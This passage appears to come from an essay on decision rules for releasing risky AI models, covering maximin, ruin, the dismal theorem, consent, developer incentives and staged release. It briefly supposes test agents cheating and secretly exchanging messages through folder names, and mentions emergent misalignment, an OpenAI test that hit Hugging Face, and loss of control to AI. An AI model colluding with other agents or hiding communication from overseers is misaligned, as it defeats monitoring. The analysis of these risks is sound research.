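Under the second condition, expected benefits help to determine whether maximin applies, but they no longer count once it does. In the first table, releasing now gains 40 units more than waiting if the model is safe. The developer would have to decide whether it cares little about this marginal benefit, not whether it cares little about the 100 units or the whole future value of AI. The condition may hold if the 40 units represent slightly better office software, but it does not if they represent deaths that an earlier release would prevent.

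*There is no core to precaution*, a reply from 2009, denies that Gardiner's principle matches people's intuitions about the central cases and argues that a collection of precautionary practices from navigation matches them better.

One of Sunstein's objections is that the argument risks being trivial. People should clearly pay $1 to remove an unknown risk of catastrophe, but real precautions cost far more. Removing the worst cases associated with AI would mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. Sunstein also imagines a new technology whose best case is a net benefit of $2 billion a year and whose worst case is a loss of $10 million. Maximin would favor banning it to avoid a loss that a country would hardly notice.

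Maximin also creates a problem for a society that faces many hazards. Suppose there are 1,000 possible catastrophes with unknown probabilities, along with other hazards that are very bad but not catastrophic, some of which are 90 per cent likely. If the society spends what maximin recommends on even one of the possible catastrophes, it may have nothing left for the hazards that are very likely to occur.

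Sunstein rejects the common criticism that maximin requires infinite aversion to risk. The criticism applies to someone who knows the probabilities and still considers only the worst case. When nobody knows the probabilities, choosing the safer option does not show how much a person would give up to avoid a small, known risk.

Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls the rule a terrible idea for regulation in general but accepts it under some conditions, including Knightian uncertainty. According to the 2024 article, the rule makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, neither option offers far greater gains, and following the rule does not cost too much. When the probability of a real catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, Sunstein thinks strong protective measures are reasonable, even if some later prove unnecessary. This is a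 sensible compromise, but it requires a rough idea of how bad the worst case is, so the developer cannot make the comparison if that case is missing from the table.

### Risks of ruin

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) reserve precaution for risks of ruin, meaning harm that spreads through a whole system and cannot be undone, such as human extinction. They give benefits no weight in these cases. A gambler who loses everything cannot keep playing, however good the later bets would have been.

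They argue that small risks accumulate when repeated. If each step has a one in 10,000 chance of ruin, the chance of ruin is 63 per cent after 10,000 steps and more than 99 per cent after 50,000. They conclude that society should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if the ruin were inevitable. They also argue that permanent harm is infinite, so no finite benefit can outweigh even a tiny chance of it.

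The argument from repetition is a good reason to count risks across many releases instead of judging each release alone. But it assumes that the risk per release does not shrink. If the risk started at 1 in 10,000 and halved with every release, the total would never exceed about 2 in 10,000. Treating a single risk of 1 in 10,000 as inevitable also overstates it by a factor of 10,000.

Treating ruin as an infinite harm causes more trouble, because it leaves no way to rank two options that both carry some chance of ruin. If a pandemic could end civilisation and the model might prevent it, the expected harm of waiting is infinite too. Taleb and colleagues would reject this use of the model. They compare introducing risky crops to prevent famine with playing Russian roulette to get out of poverty, and prefer to remove whatever is causing a threat. That is good advice if the cause is careless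 research on viruses, but it does not help against a natural pandemic.

Their test for where precaution applies is more useful for AI. They ask whether a harm could spread through the whole system. People can often judge this from how the system's parts are connected, without knowing what the harm would be. They accept cost-benefit analysis for small amounts of nuclear power, because an accident would stay local, but they oppose genetically modified crops, because these can cross with wild plants. Sunstein finds that nuclear power and genetically modified crops now look badly out of date as examples of where to apply maximin, so the test does not guarantee good verdicts. Still, the developer can use it to compare options, because one model running unchanged for millions of customers can fail everywhere at once, while a failure among a hundred monitored users is more likely to stay local.

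### The dismal theorem

Taleb and colleagues assume that ruin is infinitely bad. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the economist Weitzman (2009) shows how an ordinary economic calculation can produce a similar result when there is little evidence about extreme losses.

The model compares the present with a time about two centuries ahead. Consumption today is 1, and future consumption, after subtracting all damage, is C. People value an extra unit of consumption more when they are poorer, in proportion to C^(−η), where η is the curvature of utility. The amount they should give up today for one extra certain unit in the future is

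E[M] = β × E[C^(−η)] = β ∫ e^(−ηy) f(y) dy

Here β is the weight given to the future, y = ln C is the growth of consumption, and f(y) is its probability density. If growth follows a bell-shaped normal distribution with mean μ and a known spread s, the answer is finite:

E[M] = β × exp(−ημ + η²s²/2)

In practice nobody knows s, so people have to estimate it from n past observations and from prior assumptions whose strength Weitzman calls k. Allowing for this uncertainty replaces the normal distribution with Student's t-distribution. It looks much like the normal distribution in the middle but has fat tails, so extreme outcomes are far more likely. For very large losses, its density falls only in proportion to |y|^(−(n+k)), and E[M] becomes infinite.

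For example, if η = 2 and n + k = 20, the probability density falls by a factor of at most about a million between a loss at y = −10 and one at y = −20, but an extra unit of consumption is worth 485 million times as much at the larger loss. With a normal distribution of spread 1 centred on zero, the density would fall by a factor of e^150, and such losses would hardly matter. More observations make the density fall faster, but for any finite number of them, the value of an extra unit eventually grows faster than the density falls.

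Weitzman does not conclude that people should give up everything for the future. The model needs a level of consumption below which everyone dies, D. Weitzman derives it from λ, a counterpart for civilisation of the value of a statistical life:

D = [1 + (η − 1)λ]^(−1/(η−1))

If η is 2 and λ is 100 times yearly consumption per person, D is about 0.01, so the analysis has to include losses of up to 99 per cent of consumption. If λ is 1,000, it has to include losses of up to 99.9 per cent. The dismal theorem states that for any given n and k,

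E[M | λ] → ∞ as λ → ∞

No matter how much evidence people have, the answer can depend mainly on how much they value the survival of civilisation, and nobody knows what figure to use. Excluding the worst outcomes makes the result finite, but it then depends on where the analyst sets the cutoff.

The theorem was about climate change, but it also bears on other unforeseeable harms. Its table of outcomes lists levels of consumption, whatever their cause. If consumption stands for everything people value, the table already includes harms that nobody has imagined, because they would lower C like any other harm. With this curvature, enormous unknown benefits also cannot balance enormous unknown losses, because when η is 2, the value of extra wealth has an upper limit, as in Jones's model, while the loss has no limit until people reach D.

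The Yale economist Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, accepts that Weitzman makes an important point about which probability distributions analysts choose. But the theorem holds only under limited conditions that many uncertain situations do not meet. In another paper, Nordhaus traces the infinite expected loss to fat tails combined with unlimited exposure. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind the argument than to its particular mathematics.

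After this exchange, the theorem still serves as a warning against calculations that ignore extreme losses. It does not show that a developer should wait, because waiting may also have fat tails, and two infinite values cannot be ranked. But Weitzman agrees that the problem is much less serious when something limits the total damage in advance, for instance because the uncertainty affects only a small part of what people have. One way for a developer to limit the damage is to restrict how many people and institutions depend on a new model.

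### Outcomes nobody has listed

Weitzman's approach doesn't need a list of possible harms because it measures every harm as a loss of consumption. A developer that compares particular outcomes still has to account for the ones it has missed.

The economists Karni and Vierø proposed a rule, called reverse Bayesianism, for revising probabilities when a new possibility comes to light. The probabilities of the old possibilities shrink to make room for the new one but keep the same proportions. Suppose the conservationist with the prickly pear, who gave the moth a 0.9 probability of success and 0.1 of failure, learns that the moth might eat native plants instead. If she gives that a probability of 0.2, the old probabilities become 0.72 and 0.08, still in a ratio of nine to one.

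Steele and Stefánsson object that a discovery can also be evidence about the old possibilities. If a developer finds its test agents exchanging messages through folder names, ordinary cheating becomes more likely too, because the agents can now share tricks. The developer should therefore not simply add "coordinated attack" to its list and reduce every other probability in proportion. Reverse Bayesianism works when the discovery doesn't change the relative likelihood of the old possibilities, but developers will often find that it does.

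The rule also applies only after a discovery, but a release decision comes before it. Karni and Vierø's later model is closer to the developer's position because it includes a value for consequences that a person suspects but cannot describe. Applying it to the first table would add a column for "anything else". Steele and Stefánsson's doubts about such a catch-all apply here too, but the developer needs only the difference between the options to compare them.

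Suppose it gives "anything else" a probability of 5 per cent and puts the hidden danger at 1 per cent of the remainder. Over the listed outcomes, releasing now is worth 89 and staged release 77.2, so releasing now leads by 11.8. Multiplying by 0.95 reduces the lead to 11.2. Staged release becomes the better choice if the unlisted outcomes are, on average, more than

11.2/0.05 = 224

units worse after an immediate release. The developer still has to judge whether such a gap is plausible, and the 5 per cent is a guess. But it can use evidence for this judgement, such as how much damage past surprises did when many people had access to a system and when few did.

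### Whether unknown harms and unknown benefits cancel

Many people would say that the gap is zero. If nobody knows what the unlisted outcomes are, good surprises seem as likely as bad ones, so they cancel out and the developer can consider only the outcomes it knows about. Without some such assumption, it is hard to see how anyone could decide anything, since every action has countless unknown consequences.

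The philosopher James Lenman disputed this assumption in 2000. Most of an action's consequences lie in the distant future, and nobody can foresee them. In Lenman's example, a bandit spares a pregnant woman whose distant descendant is Hitler. Lenman argued that ignorance about such effects does not justify treating good and bad ones as equally likely. He concluded that people who judge actions only by their consequences have almost no basis for their judgements.

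In 2016 Hilary Greaves, a philosopher at Oxford, defended the symmetry assumption for some cases but not others. Helping someone across a road may change who meets whom, and so who is born, but there is no more reason to expect a tyrant from helping than from not helping. Greaves argued that people can reasonably ignore the unknown effects in such cases. She rejected the assumption for cases where people have reasons to expect particular kinds of good effects and different reasons to expect particular kinds of bad ones, and cannot tell how those reasons balance. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness.

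Releasing a more capable model is one of the complex cases. The history of the internet gives us reason to expect valuable uses that nobody planned, but emergent misalignment and the Hugging Face attack give us reason to expect unplanned harmful behaviour too. These reasons come from different sources and may not be equally strong.

In 2021 the philosopher Andreas Mogensen explored a permissive rule for choosing when no single probability can be justified. It allows any option unless some alternative is better on every reasonable assignment of probabilities. If every figure for p between 1 and 20 per cent is reasonable, the rule permits releasing now, staging the release or waiting. If the range is 5 to 20 per cent, it rules out releasing now, because staged release is better at every value in that range, but it still permits the other two. Some readers will think this too little guidance,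 but a more definite answer would go beyond the evidence.

There are also two reasons to expect the unlisted outcomes to be worse than the listed ones. A plan usually depends on several things going right, so a factor the planners left out is more likely to harm the plan than improve it. Developers also tend to pick the option that scores best on their list, and an option may score well partly because some of its problems are missing from that list. Both reasons count most against new and ambitious plans, but they can also count against waiting if its success depends on competitors holding back too.

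Unknown benefits and harms could cancel out in a choice between using the technology and giving it up forever, but not in a choice between using it this year and next. Waiting mostly postpones the benefits, while some harms are permanent. Hansson's test is whether an effect would be just as plausible if the choice were not made, and this is a better guide than a general claim that unknown benefits and harms are symmetrical. A developer can ignore unknown effects that it has equal reason to expect from all its options, but should consider those linked to something that differs between the options, such as the number of users or how easily it can withdraw the model.

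### How large the benefits would have to be

One way to compare the rules is to find how large the gain from immediate release must be before it becomes the best choice under each rule. The next table raises the gain of 100 from releasing now when there is no hidden danger, and keeps every other figure from the first payoff table the same.

| Rule | Gain needed for an immediate release |
|---|---|
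| Maximin | no gain is enough |
| Ban on options that could lose more than 500 | no gain is enough |
| Minimax regret | more than 1,060 |
| Both possibilities equally likely | more than 1,040 |
| Expected value with a 10 per cent chance of danger | more than 169 |
| Expected value with a 1 per cent chance of danger | more than 88 |

Benefits count in full under expected value, whether the probabilities come from evidence or from treating both possibilities as equally likely. They also count under minimax regret, because a large enough gain makes holding back the option with the greatest possible regret. They do not count under maximin. A ban on intolerable losses limits their role, since they can favour staged release over waiting but cannot justify a release that might lose 1,000 units. Gardiner's and Sunstein's conditions also limit it, because maximin still applies when the possible gains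 are small, while large gains are a reason not to use it.

A developer that can defend a probability range, even a wide one, should use it, because maximin discards whatever the developer knows about the odds. When it cannot defend any range and the possible loss is catastrophic, the most reasonable approach seems to be to rule out options that could have intolerable outcomes and then compare the benefits of the rest. This prevents one optimistic forecast from justifying a risk of any size, while still counting the benefits to people who would gain from the model when choosing among the remaining options.

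## Asking whether gains to some justify risks to others

Break-even calculations and payoff tables add up gains and losses as if one person received them all. But the people who gain most from an early release may not be the ones who lose most if it goes wrong, and many of those at risk have no say in the decision. The total can be positive even if some people end up worse off, so a positive total doesn't show whether a developer may impose the risk on them.

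### What carries over from surgery

Bostrom's comparison between launching superintelligence and risky surgery holds in part. Doing nothing is not safe for someone who is already dying, and surgeons also operate without knowing every possible complication.

Surgery is permissible mainly because the patient who takes the risk also gets the benefit, and because she hears the main risks and can refuse. If she is too young to decide, her parents must decide for her sake, not for the sake of other patients. A surgeon who operated on a whole town because a tenth of its residents were ill would go to prison, even if the town's average life expectancy rose. A company that launches a dangerous AI system is more like that surgeon, because it exposes people to risk from a system they never asked for and may not need.

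### Two people, five tests

Suppose a developer can launch a very powerful AI now, with a 5 per cent chance that it kills everyone, or first spend some years on safety work that would remove the danger. One person is 80 and gravely ill, with about a year to live. A successful launch now would produce a cure in time and give her ten years instead. Another is 10 and healthy, with about 80 years ahead of him. He would get the same medicine long before he needs it even if the developer waits. The table gives the years of life each can expect.

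| | Wait | Launch now |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 80, gravely ill | 1 | 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 |
| Aged 10, healthy | 80 | 0.95 × 80 = 76 |

If they care only about length of life, she should want the launch unless the risk is above 90 per cent, and he should oppose it however small the risk, because he gains nothing from speed.

A developer that wants to maximise total expected welfare would launch if she and he were the only two people affected, because she gains 8.5 years and he loses 4. In a larger population, a launch raises the total if more than 32 per cent of people are in her position, and no country has that many. But if the risk is 1 per cent, the share needed falls to 8.2 per cent, so the launch could count as an improvement even though more than 90 per cent of people were worse off.

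Contractualists reject this kind of addition. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon asks whether anyone could reasonably reject the principle behind an action. He compares objections one person at a time, so many small gains can't outweigh one person's large loss. Ex ante contractualists look at each person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. A strict version requires everyone's prospects to improve, so the 10-year-old's loss rules out the launch. If speed also gave him one extra year, his prospects would improve at any risk below 1.2 per cent. A looser version compares the largest objection on each side. The 80-year-old's objection is larger, since she would lose 8.5 expected years by waiting and he would lose 4 from a launch, but he can reply that she has already had 80 years and he has had 10.

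Ex post contractualists consider the complaints of the people who end up harmed, and they do not let a developer discount those complaints because each person was unlikely to be a victim. In 2015 the philosopher Johann Frick described a case that makes this look too strict. A virus will kill a million children. One vaccine would save them all but leave each of them partly paralysed. Another would give each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of complete protection and otherwise do nothing. Every parent would choose the second vaccine. But about 1,000 children would then die, and each of them would have a stronger complaint than a child who survives with paralysis, so the ex post view rejects that choice. By similar reasoning, we would have to ban air travel, because planes occasionally crash into people who never fly.

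The ex ante and ex post tests give different results when a harm strikes a few people out of many. If an AI product has 100 million users and one chance in a million of ruining each user's life, each user runs a tiny risk but the product will ruin about 100 lives. The tests can agree about extinction, because either everyone dies or nobody does. An ex post contractualist who multiplies a complaint by the chance that anyone will have it counts 5 per cent of the boy's 80 years, or 4 years, which matches the ex ante figure. One who allows no discount compares his 80 lost years with the 9 that she loses by waiting, and forbids the launch however small the risk.

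Hansson starts from a right not to face risks that others impose. Others may override this right only if the exposure belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Drivers, for example, endanger one another, but each gets to drive in return. The 10-year-old might accept some risk for the sake of the old because others will take risks for him when he is old. This is a good argument for accepting many of the smaller harms of medical AI. It does not work for a launch that might kill everyone, because he might not live to benefit. It is also harder to apply to people outside the exchange. A farmer in a country with no AI industry imposes no comparable risk on Californians, so a Californian developer would have to show what the farmer gets in return.

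Getting actual consent from everyone is impossible, since one refusal among 8.3 billion people would block the launch. Waiting doesn't have everyone's consent either, because the 80-year-old objects to it. Her objection is weaker in one respect, since the developer did not cause her illness and most people think killing someone is worse than failing to save them.

A democratic vote is the practical substitute, but it excludes the 10-year-old and people who are not yet born. A vote in the United States would cover only about 4 per cent of the people at risk, and an ageing electorate might vote to expose its children to the risk. A vote is still better than a company's private decision, because opponents can argue their case beforehand and voters can change their minds later, unless the harm has made that impossible.

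Hansson's test seems the most useful of these for a release decision. It explains why people can accept traffic and vaccines without accepting every gamble with a favourable average outcome. A developer can also apply much of it without estimating a probability, by asking who bears the risk, what they get in return and whether the exchange would still hold after a bad outcome.

### Agreeing to a harm nobody can describe

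Consent normally requires some idea of what one is agreeing to, but medicine has a partial solution. American rules on research with human subjects require investigators, where appropriate, to tell volunteers that a treatment may carry risks that are "currently unforeseeable". In London in March 2006, six healthy men took TGN1412, an experimental antibody, at one five-hundredth of a dose that had appeared safe in animals. Within hours, their immune systems were attacking their organs. All six survived. They had agreed to a trial with unknown risks, but nobody had described this reaction to them beforehand.

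The volunteers' consent had some meaning because they knew that only a few people would take the drug, in a hospital, and that nobody was volunteering on anyone else's behalf. Similarly, people can agree to try a new AI model with unknown faults if they know who will be exposed, for how long and how they can leave. A small trial among volunteers can meet these conditions, but a general release cannot, because it also affects people who have never used the model. They cannot opt out of its effects, and only customers are shown a warning in the terms of service.

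Compensation has similar limits. Economists often count a policy as an improvement if the winners gain enough to repay the losers, even if they never do. The losers will care whether they are actually paid. A developer could in principle pay people in advance for bearing the risk. At the earlier figure of $1,000 a person for a one in 10,000 chance of death, paying every American would cost $340 billion. That is more than the $200 billion cost of waiting a year in the earlier example, so a developer that had to pay would wait. But neither the developer nor the people at risk know how much the payment should be when nobody can describe the harm.

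Compensating people after they are harmed avoids the need to set a price in advance. An all-risks insurance policy covers accidental damage without naming every cause, and liability can make a company pay for harms it did not foresee. But compensation works only if the money is available, does little for people who have died, and would be impossible after human extinction.

### The risks Altman would accept

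In an October 2026 interview with Politico, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, argued for accepting some harm from AI. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’*, reports that Altman would not give up the technology's benefits to guarantee that there were no major hacks, scams or misuse, because he thinks people will do "orders of magnitude" more good with it than bad. His position was narrower than some headlines implied, since he was willing to "accept bounded risks, accept risks that we understand", but not "the really catastrophic risk". According to Sunil (2026), in *Sam Altman says the world should accept ‘some bad things’*, that risk includes a serious loss of control to AI.

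A good argument for this position is that preventing every scam would mean keeping most people away from the technology, as it would have with the telephone. Altman regards that as a harm in itself because people would lose benefits and some control over their own future.

Comparing total gains with total losses does not settle who should bear the losses. Suppose 100 million people each gain $100 from an AI product, while swindlers use it to take $100,000 from each of 1,000 victims. The gains total $10 billion, which is 100 times the losses of $100 million. Collecting $1 from each user would repay every victim in full, but if nobody collects it, the victims have lost their savings so that others could each gain $100.

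The appeal to people's agency has the same gap, because it applies to users who choose to take a risk, and Hugging Face never agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. Sunil reports that Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, objected to a handful of technology executives making decisions about safety for everyone else. Sunil also reports that the AI sceptic Gary Marcus accused Altman of asking the public to put up with harm that makes the companies rich. Altman's motives don't affect whether the argument is sound, but DeSantis's objection about who decides would still apply even if the benefits were as large as Altman expects.

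The bargain as Altman describes it does not cover unforeseeable harms. Nobody can understand a harm that has not been described, or tell whether it is bounded unless something else limits it, such as the number of users or the developer's ability to withdraw the model. Taken literally, the rule supports releases that limit exposure, but it gives little support to a general release of a system much stronger than any before it.

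Altman has been firmer about catastrophe. *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (Shontell, 2026) reports that he considers no gamble with humanity acceptable and promised to defy investors if OpenAI needed to pause or stop. He also called a 10 per cent risk of AI killing people by the end of the decade unacceptable and denied that OpenAI was taking such a risk, but said that no company had solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems act on human values. These statements are hard to reconcile, because building stronger systems involves some gamble if nobody has solved alignment. Rejecting a 10 per cent risk also leaves open whether 1 per cent would be acceptable.

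Others in the industry think the risk is already above Altman's limit. Shontell reports that Elon Musk puts it at 10 to 20 per cent and Amodei at 10 to 25 per cent. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years at more than 10 per cent. Franzen worries more about people using AI to oppress and kill one another, in which case some people would gain and others would lose even if humanity survived.

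### Hendrycks and the utilitarians

Some critics think adding up welfare is itself dangerous. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued this in *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, September 2026). The essay is about total utilitarianism, the view that the right action produces the largest sum of well-being among all beings that can feel, with no special priority for humans. If AIs can feel, get more pleasure than people from the same resources, and can exist in much larger numbers, then the largest total may come from giving them nearly everything. Hendrycks cites a paper by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom that discusses such beings and describes a compromise in which humans keep 0.01 per cent of resources.

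According to Hendrycks, this reasoning could endanger humanity even if nobody at an AI company wants extinction. Suppose the public votes to keep humans in control of society. An employee who believes that AIs with utilitarian values would govern better might release them anyway, accepting some risk of extinction for greater total wellbeing. Hendrycks considers this profoundly undemocratic, because a small group would be risking everyone's future based on a moral theory that most people reject.

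The evidence that such views guide company decisions is weak. Hendrycks points to personal ties between senior staff and effective altruism, a movement with utilitarian leanings, and to an estimate by the Berkeley researcher Andrew Critch that about 10 per cent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they believe AI will be morally superior. Neither shows that a company decided any release on utilitarian grounds.

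Utilitarians also have good replies. An AI with arbitrary goals would not maximise anyone's well-being, so utilitarians need safe AI as much as everyone else does. Counting future people usually makes extinction look far worse, and doing so lowered Bostrom's limit from 97 per cent to 12. People can also dislike a conclusion that is correct, as slave owners would have disliked what impartial concern for everyone required of them.

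Hendrycks's alternative, Eigenism, weights each person's concern for others by how closely connected they are. In *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*, a response to an earlier paper on Eigenism, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog asks whether you can be 360 billion times more important, morally, than a foreign stranger. Whatever the exact weights, Eigenism seems a poor guide to when it is acceptable to impose risks on strangers, because a developer in California could give a child in Kenya less weight than colleagues who own shares in the company. But the democratic objection does not depend on Eigenism. Employees have no authority to risk other people's lives on a moral theory, even one they are certain of, and executives have no authority to risk them on a forecast of economic growth.

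### How much risk the public accepts

Older research suggests that people take benefits into account but apply stricter limits to risks they have not chosen. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr compared accident rates with the benefits of various activities and concluded that the public accepts voluntary risks about 1,000 times as large as involuntary ones. Critics found that the figure depended heavily on his method. In 1978 Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, about 30 activities and technologies. The members generally thought existing risks were too high, but they would accept more risk from activities they considered more beneficial. This finding gives Altman's argument some support, though the sample was small and the study predates modern AI.

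In 2025, the Future of Life Institute asked 2,000 American adults directly about AI, and 64 per cent thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. The institute itself campaigns for this position. Because "proven safe" doesn't specify a level of risk, the poll doesn't show whether people would accept a risk of one in a thousand or one in a million, but it suggests that most would reject a risk of several per cent.

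Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. This result is evidence of how large researchers think the danger is, but not that they or anyone else consider it acceptable.

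### Why a developer accepts more risk

Even a developer that judges the danger accurately may take more risk than the public would want, because it receives much of the gain and bears little of the loss. Suppose that releasing a model now instead of next year is worth 48 billion dollars to the public and brings the company an extra 30 billion in profit. A catastrophe would wipe out the company, which is worth 1 trillion dollars, but its shareholders cannot lose more than that. The company's break-even risk is

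30 billion / 1,000 billion = 3 per cent

If the catastrophe would kill all Americans, the public's break-even risk is about 0.0014 per cent, as in the earlier calculation for a one-year delay. The company would therefore accept about 2,000 times as much risk as the public. Executives would die in such a catastrophe too, which gives them a personal reason for caution that they lack when harms fall only on other people. But an executive who stood to gain $500,000 and valued their own life at $50 million would still break even at 1 per cent, about 700 times the public's figure.

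Competition makes the problem worse. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that companies go ahead partly for money and partly because they believe "If we don't do it, somebody else will." *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) compares this to the nuclear arms race, in which taking part can serve each competitor's short-term interests but leave everyone worse off.

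A company may justify a dangerous release by saying that somebody else would do it anyway. This is a good excuse if a rival would release an equally dangerous model to the same customers, because holding back then achieves little. But the excuse fails if each release adds a separate danger. Suppose five companies each plan a release with an independent 1 per cent chance of disaster. Together they create a risk of 4.9 per cent. If one company holds back, the total falls to 3.9 per cent, which is a reduction of almost the full 1 per cent risk from its own release.

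Competition also gives the decision to whoever is most optimistic. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg have called this the unilateralist's curse. If five companies independently assess a dangerous system, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one of them releases it is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41 per cent

Customers and investors may not correct the mistake. *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent* points out that Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests for years and that 346 people died in crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, yet both companies remain giants in their industries. These two cases show that a large company can cut corners and stay in business, though not that cutting corners is usually profitable.

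Altman has promised to put safety before investors. Oreskovic (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* that he also wants the industry to set competition aside on safety. Such promises may be sincere, but a company that keeps them can lose customers to one that doesn't. Krueger thinks companies are wrong to assume that nobody can stop the race, and proposes restricting access to the huge quantities of chips it requires. This restriction would apply to optimistic companies as well as cautious ones.

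## Setting a pace that allows harms to be found in time

Slowing down protects people only if someone discovers the harms in the meantime and can still act on them. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described why this is hard in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and the problem is now called Collingridge's dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) give a possible AI example in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. Once schools rely on language models, they may be unable to give them up, even if the models turn out to harm learning.

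Pace matters because more people are exposed to a harm while it is still hidden. If a harm takes six months to show and the number of users doubles every month, the model will have 64 times as many users when the first cases come to light as when those cases began. If the number doubles every six months, it will have only twice as many. People also need time to respond. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the Tolkien character who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree.

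### The option value of waiting

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied irreversible choices, such as developing a natural area. They showed that if people will know more later, comparing average gains and losses makes the irreversible choice look better than it is, because the comparison leaves out the value of keeping the choice open, known as the option value of waiting.

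Suppose a new model would bring society a net gain of 10 units a year if it is safe, but has a 30 per cent chance of a hidden danger that would instead cause a net loss of 20 units a year. The expected value of release is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 unit a year. If only two years count and release is permanent, releasing now is worth 2 units. Now suppose a year of research would reveal for certain whether the danger exists. The developer could wait and release the model only if it is safe, which is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 units. Waiting is much better, even though immediate release has a positive expected value. If the research revealed nothing, waiting would be worth only 1 unit, so the other 6 units are the option value.

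The result depends on the assumptions that release is permanent and that research can find the danger without anyone using the model. The table shows the result under different assumptions.

| | Release to everyone now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| Research reveals the danger, release is permanent | 2 | 7 |
| Research reveals the danger, developer can withdraw | 8 | 7 |
| Only use reveals the danger, release is permanent | 2 | 1 |
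| Only use reveals the danger, developer can withdraw | 8 | 1 |

Waiting wins only in the first row. In the third, a partial release beats both options. If the developer gives the model to a share x of users in the first year, and this has a chance s of exposing the danger if there is one, the decision is worth

1 + x + 6s(1 − x)

If the chance of exposing the danger equals the share of users included, the best share is 58 per cent, and the release is worth about 3. But if a trial among a tenth of users had a 90 per cent chance of exposing the danger, it would be worth nearly 6, almost as much as learning the answer from research alone. The case for staged release therefore depends mostly on how likely a small trial is to expose the danger.

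### When faster growth calls for slower adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman model learning by waiting. Each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, in which case some of the sectors that have adopted it cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster lowers the probability that one is coming, even if nobody uses the technology. In the main example, this probability starts at 20 per cent and falls to about 8 per cent after 20 such years and to 3 per cent after 40.

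The best policy is to adopt slowly at first and speed up once a disaster looks unlikely. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8 per cent.

The wait is longer because the damage grows along with the technology's abilities. At a discount rate of 4 per cent, permanent damage that grows by 2.6 per cent a year has a discounted total of 1/(0.04 − 0.026), or about 71 times the first year's damage. If the damage grows by 3.8 per cent a year, the total is 500 times the first year's damage. Faster growth also makes the future benefits larger, but most of them lie far ahead, so a short delay loses much less than being trapped with a harmful technology would.

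This argument usefully shows that larger expected benefits don't always justify more speed, but it holds only if the damage grows in proportion to the benefits and exceeds them. That is plausible for cyberattacks but less so for wrong answers about cooking, for example. The effect also takes time to appear. The paper's formula implies that with faster growth the first sectors adopt sooner, after about 9 years instead of 18, even though the last ones adopt later.

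The 40 and 60 years depend on the example's assumptions and are not a timetable for AI. In the example, the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so early adopters gain almost nothing, and a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years on average to arrive. Acemoglu and Lensman's more practical suggestion is to vary the pace by use, letting companies in low-risk sectors choose whether to adopt the technology while keeping it out of the most dangerous sectors until there is more evidence. Companies bear only part of the damage they cause, so they adopt too fast and sometimes in the wrong order, starting where profits are high instead of where harm is low.

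### Harms that only use reveals

Many developers doubt that waiting teaches much. Sam Altman said in a 2025 interview that the only way to address AI's risks is to "ship product and learn". Gans (2024) makes the economic case for this view in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. Laboratory tests can find direct effects, but some harms arise from how people react. A new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short test but change behaviour when millions use it.

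If harms can be discovered only through use and the developer can withdraw the model, Gans finds that society should adopt it faster than it otherwise would. Even a fairly pessimistic planner may accept a loss in the first year to learn whether the model is dangerous. In the numerical example, the first year brings a loss on average when the chance of danger exceeds 33 per cent, but release remains worthwhile up to 50 per cent. If nobody can withdraw the model, a planner who would otherwise have released it to everyone should release it less widely, while one who would have refused may do better to allow limited use.

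Learning by use works only if somebody notices the harm and connects it to the model. Gans's planner sees a clear signal, but a teacher whose pupils write worse each year may blame phones, the pandemic or the previous teacher. It also doesn't help against a harm so large that nobody could apply the lesson afterwards.

Gans adds that by the time a harm from one kind of AI appears, other kinds may be too far behind to replace it. Similarly, military requirements shaped the early choice of nuclear reactor designs, and later builders largely kept to them. Public money for less popular AI designs would make it easier to switch.

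### Trials with a second decision

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes a policy between waiting and full release. The regulator first decides whether a model can go straight to the public or must have a limited trial. After a trial, it uses the results to decide whether to approve the model or have it withdrawn. If a release can't be reversed, a trial serves no purpose, and the regulator just allows or forbids the release.

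The size of the trial depends on what it is likely to teach. Guerreiro and colleagues write the chance of getting useful information from µ users as

(µ/κ)^α

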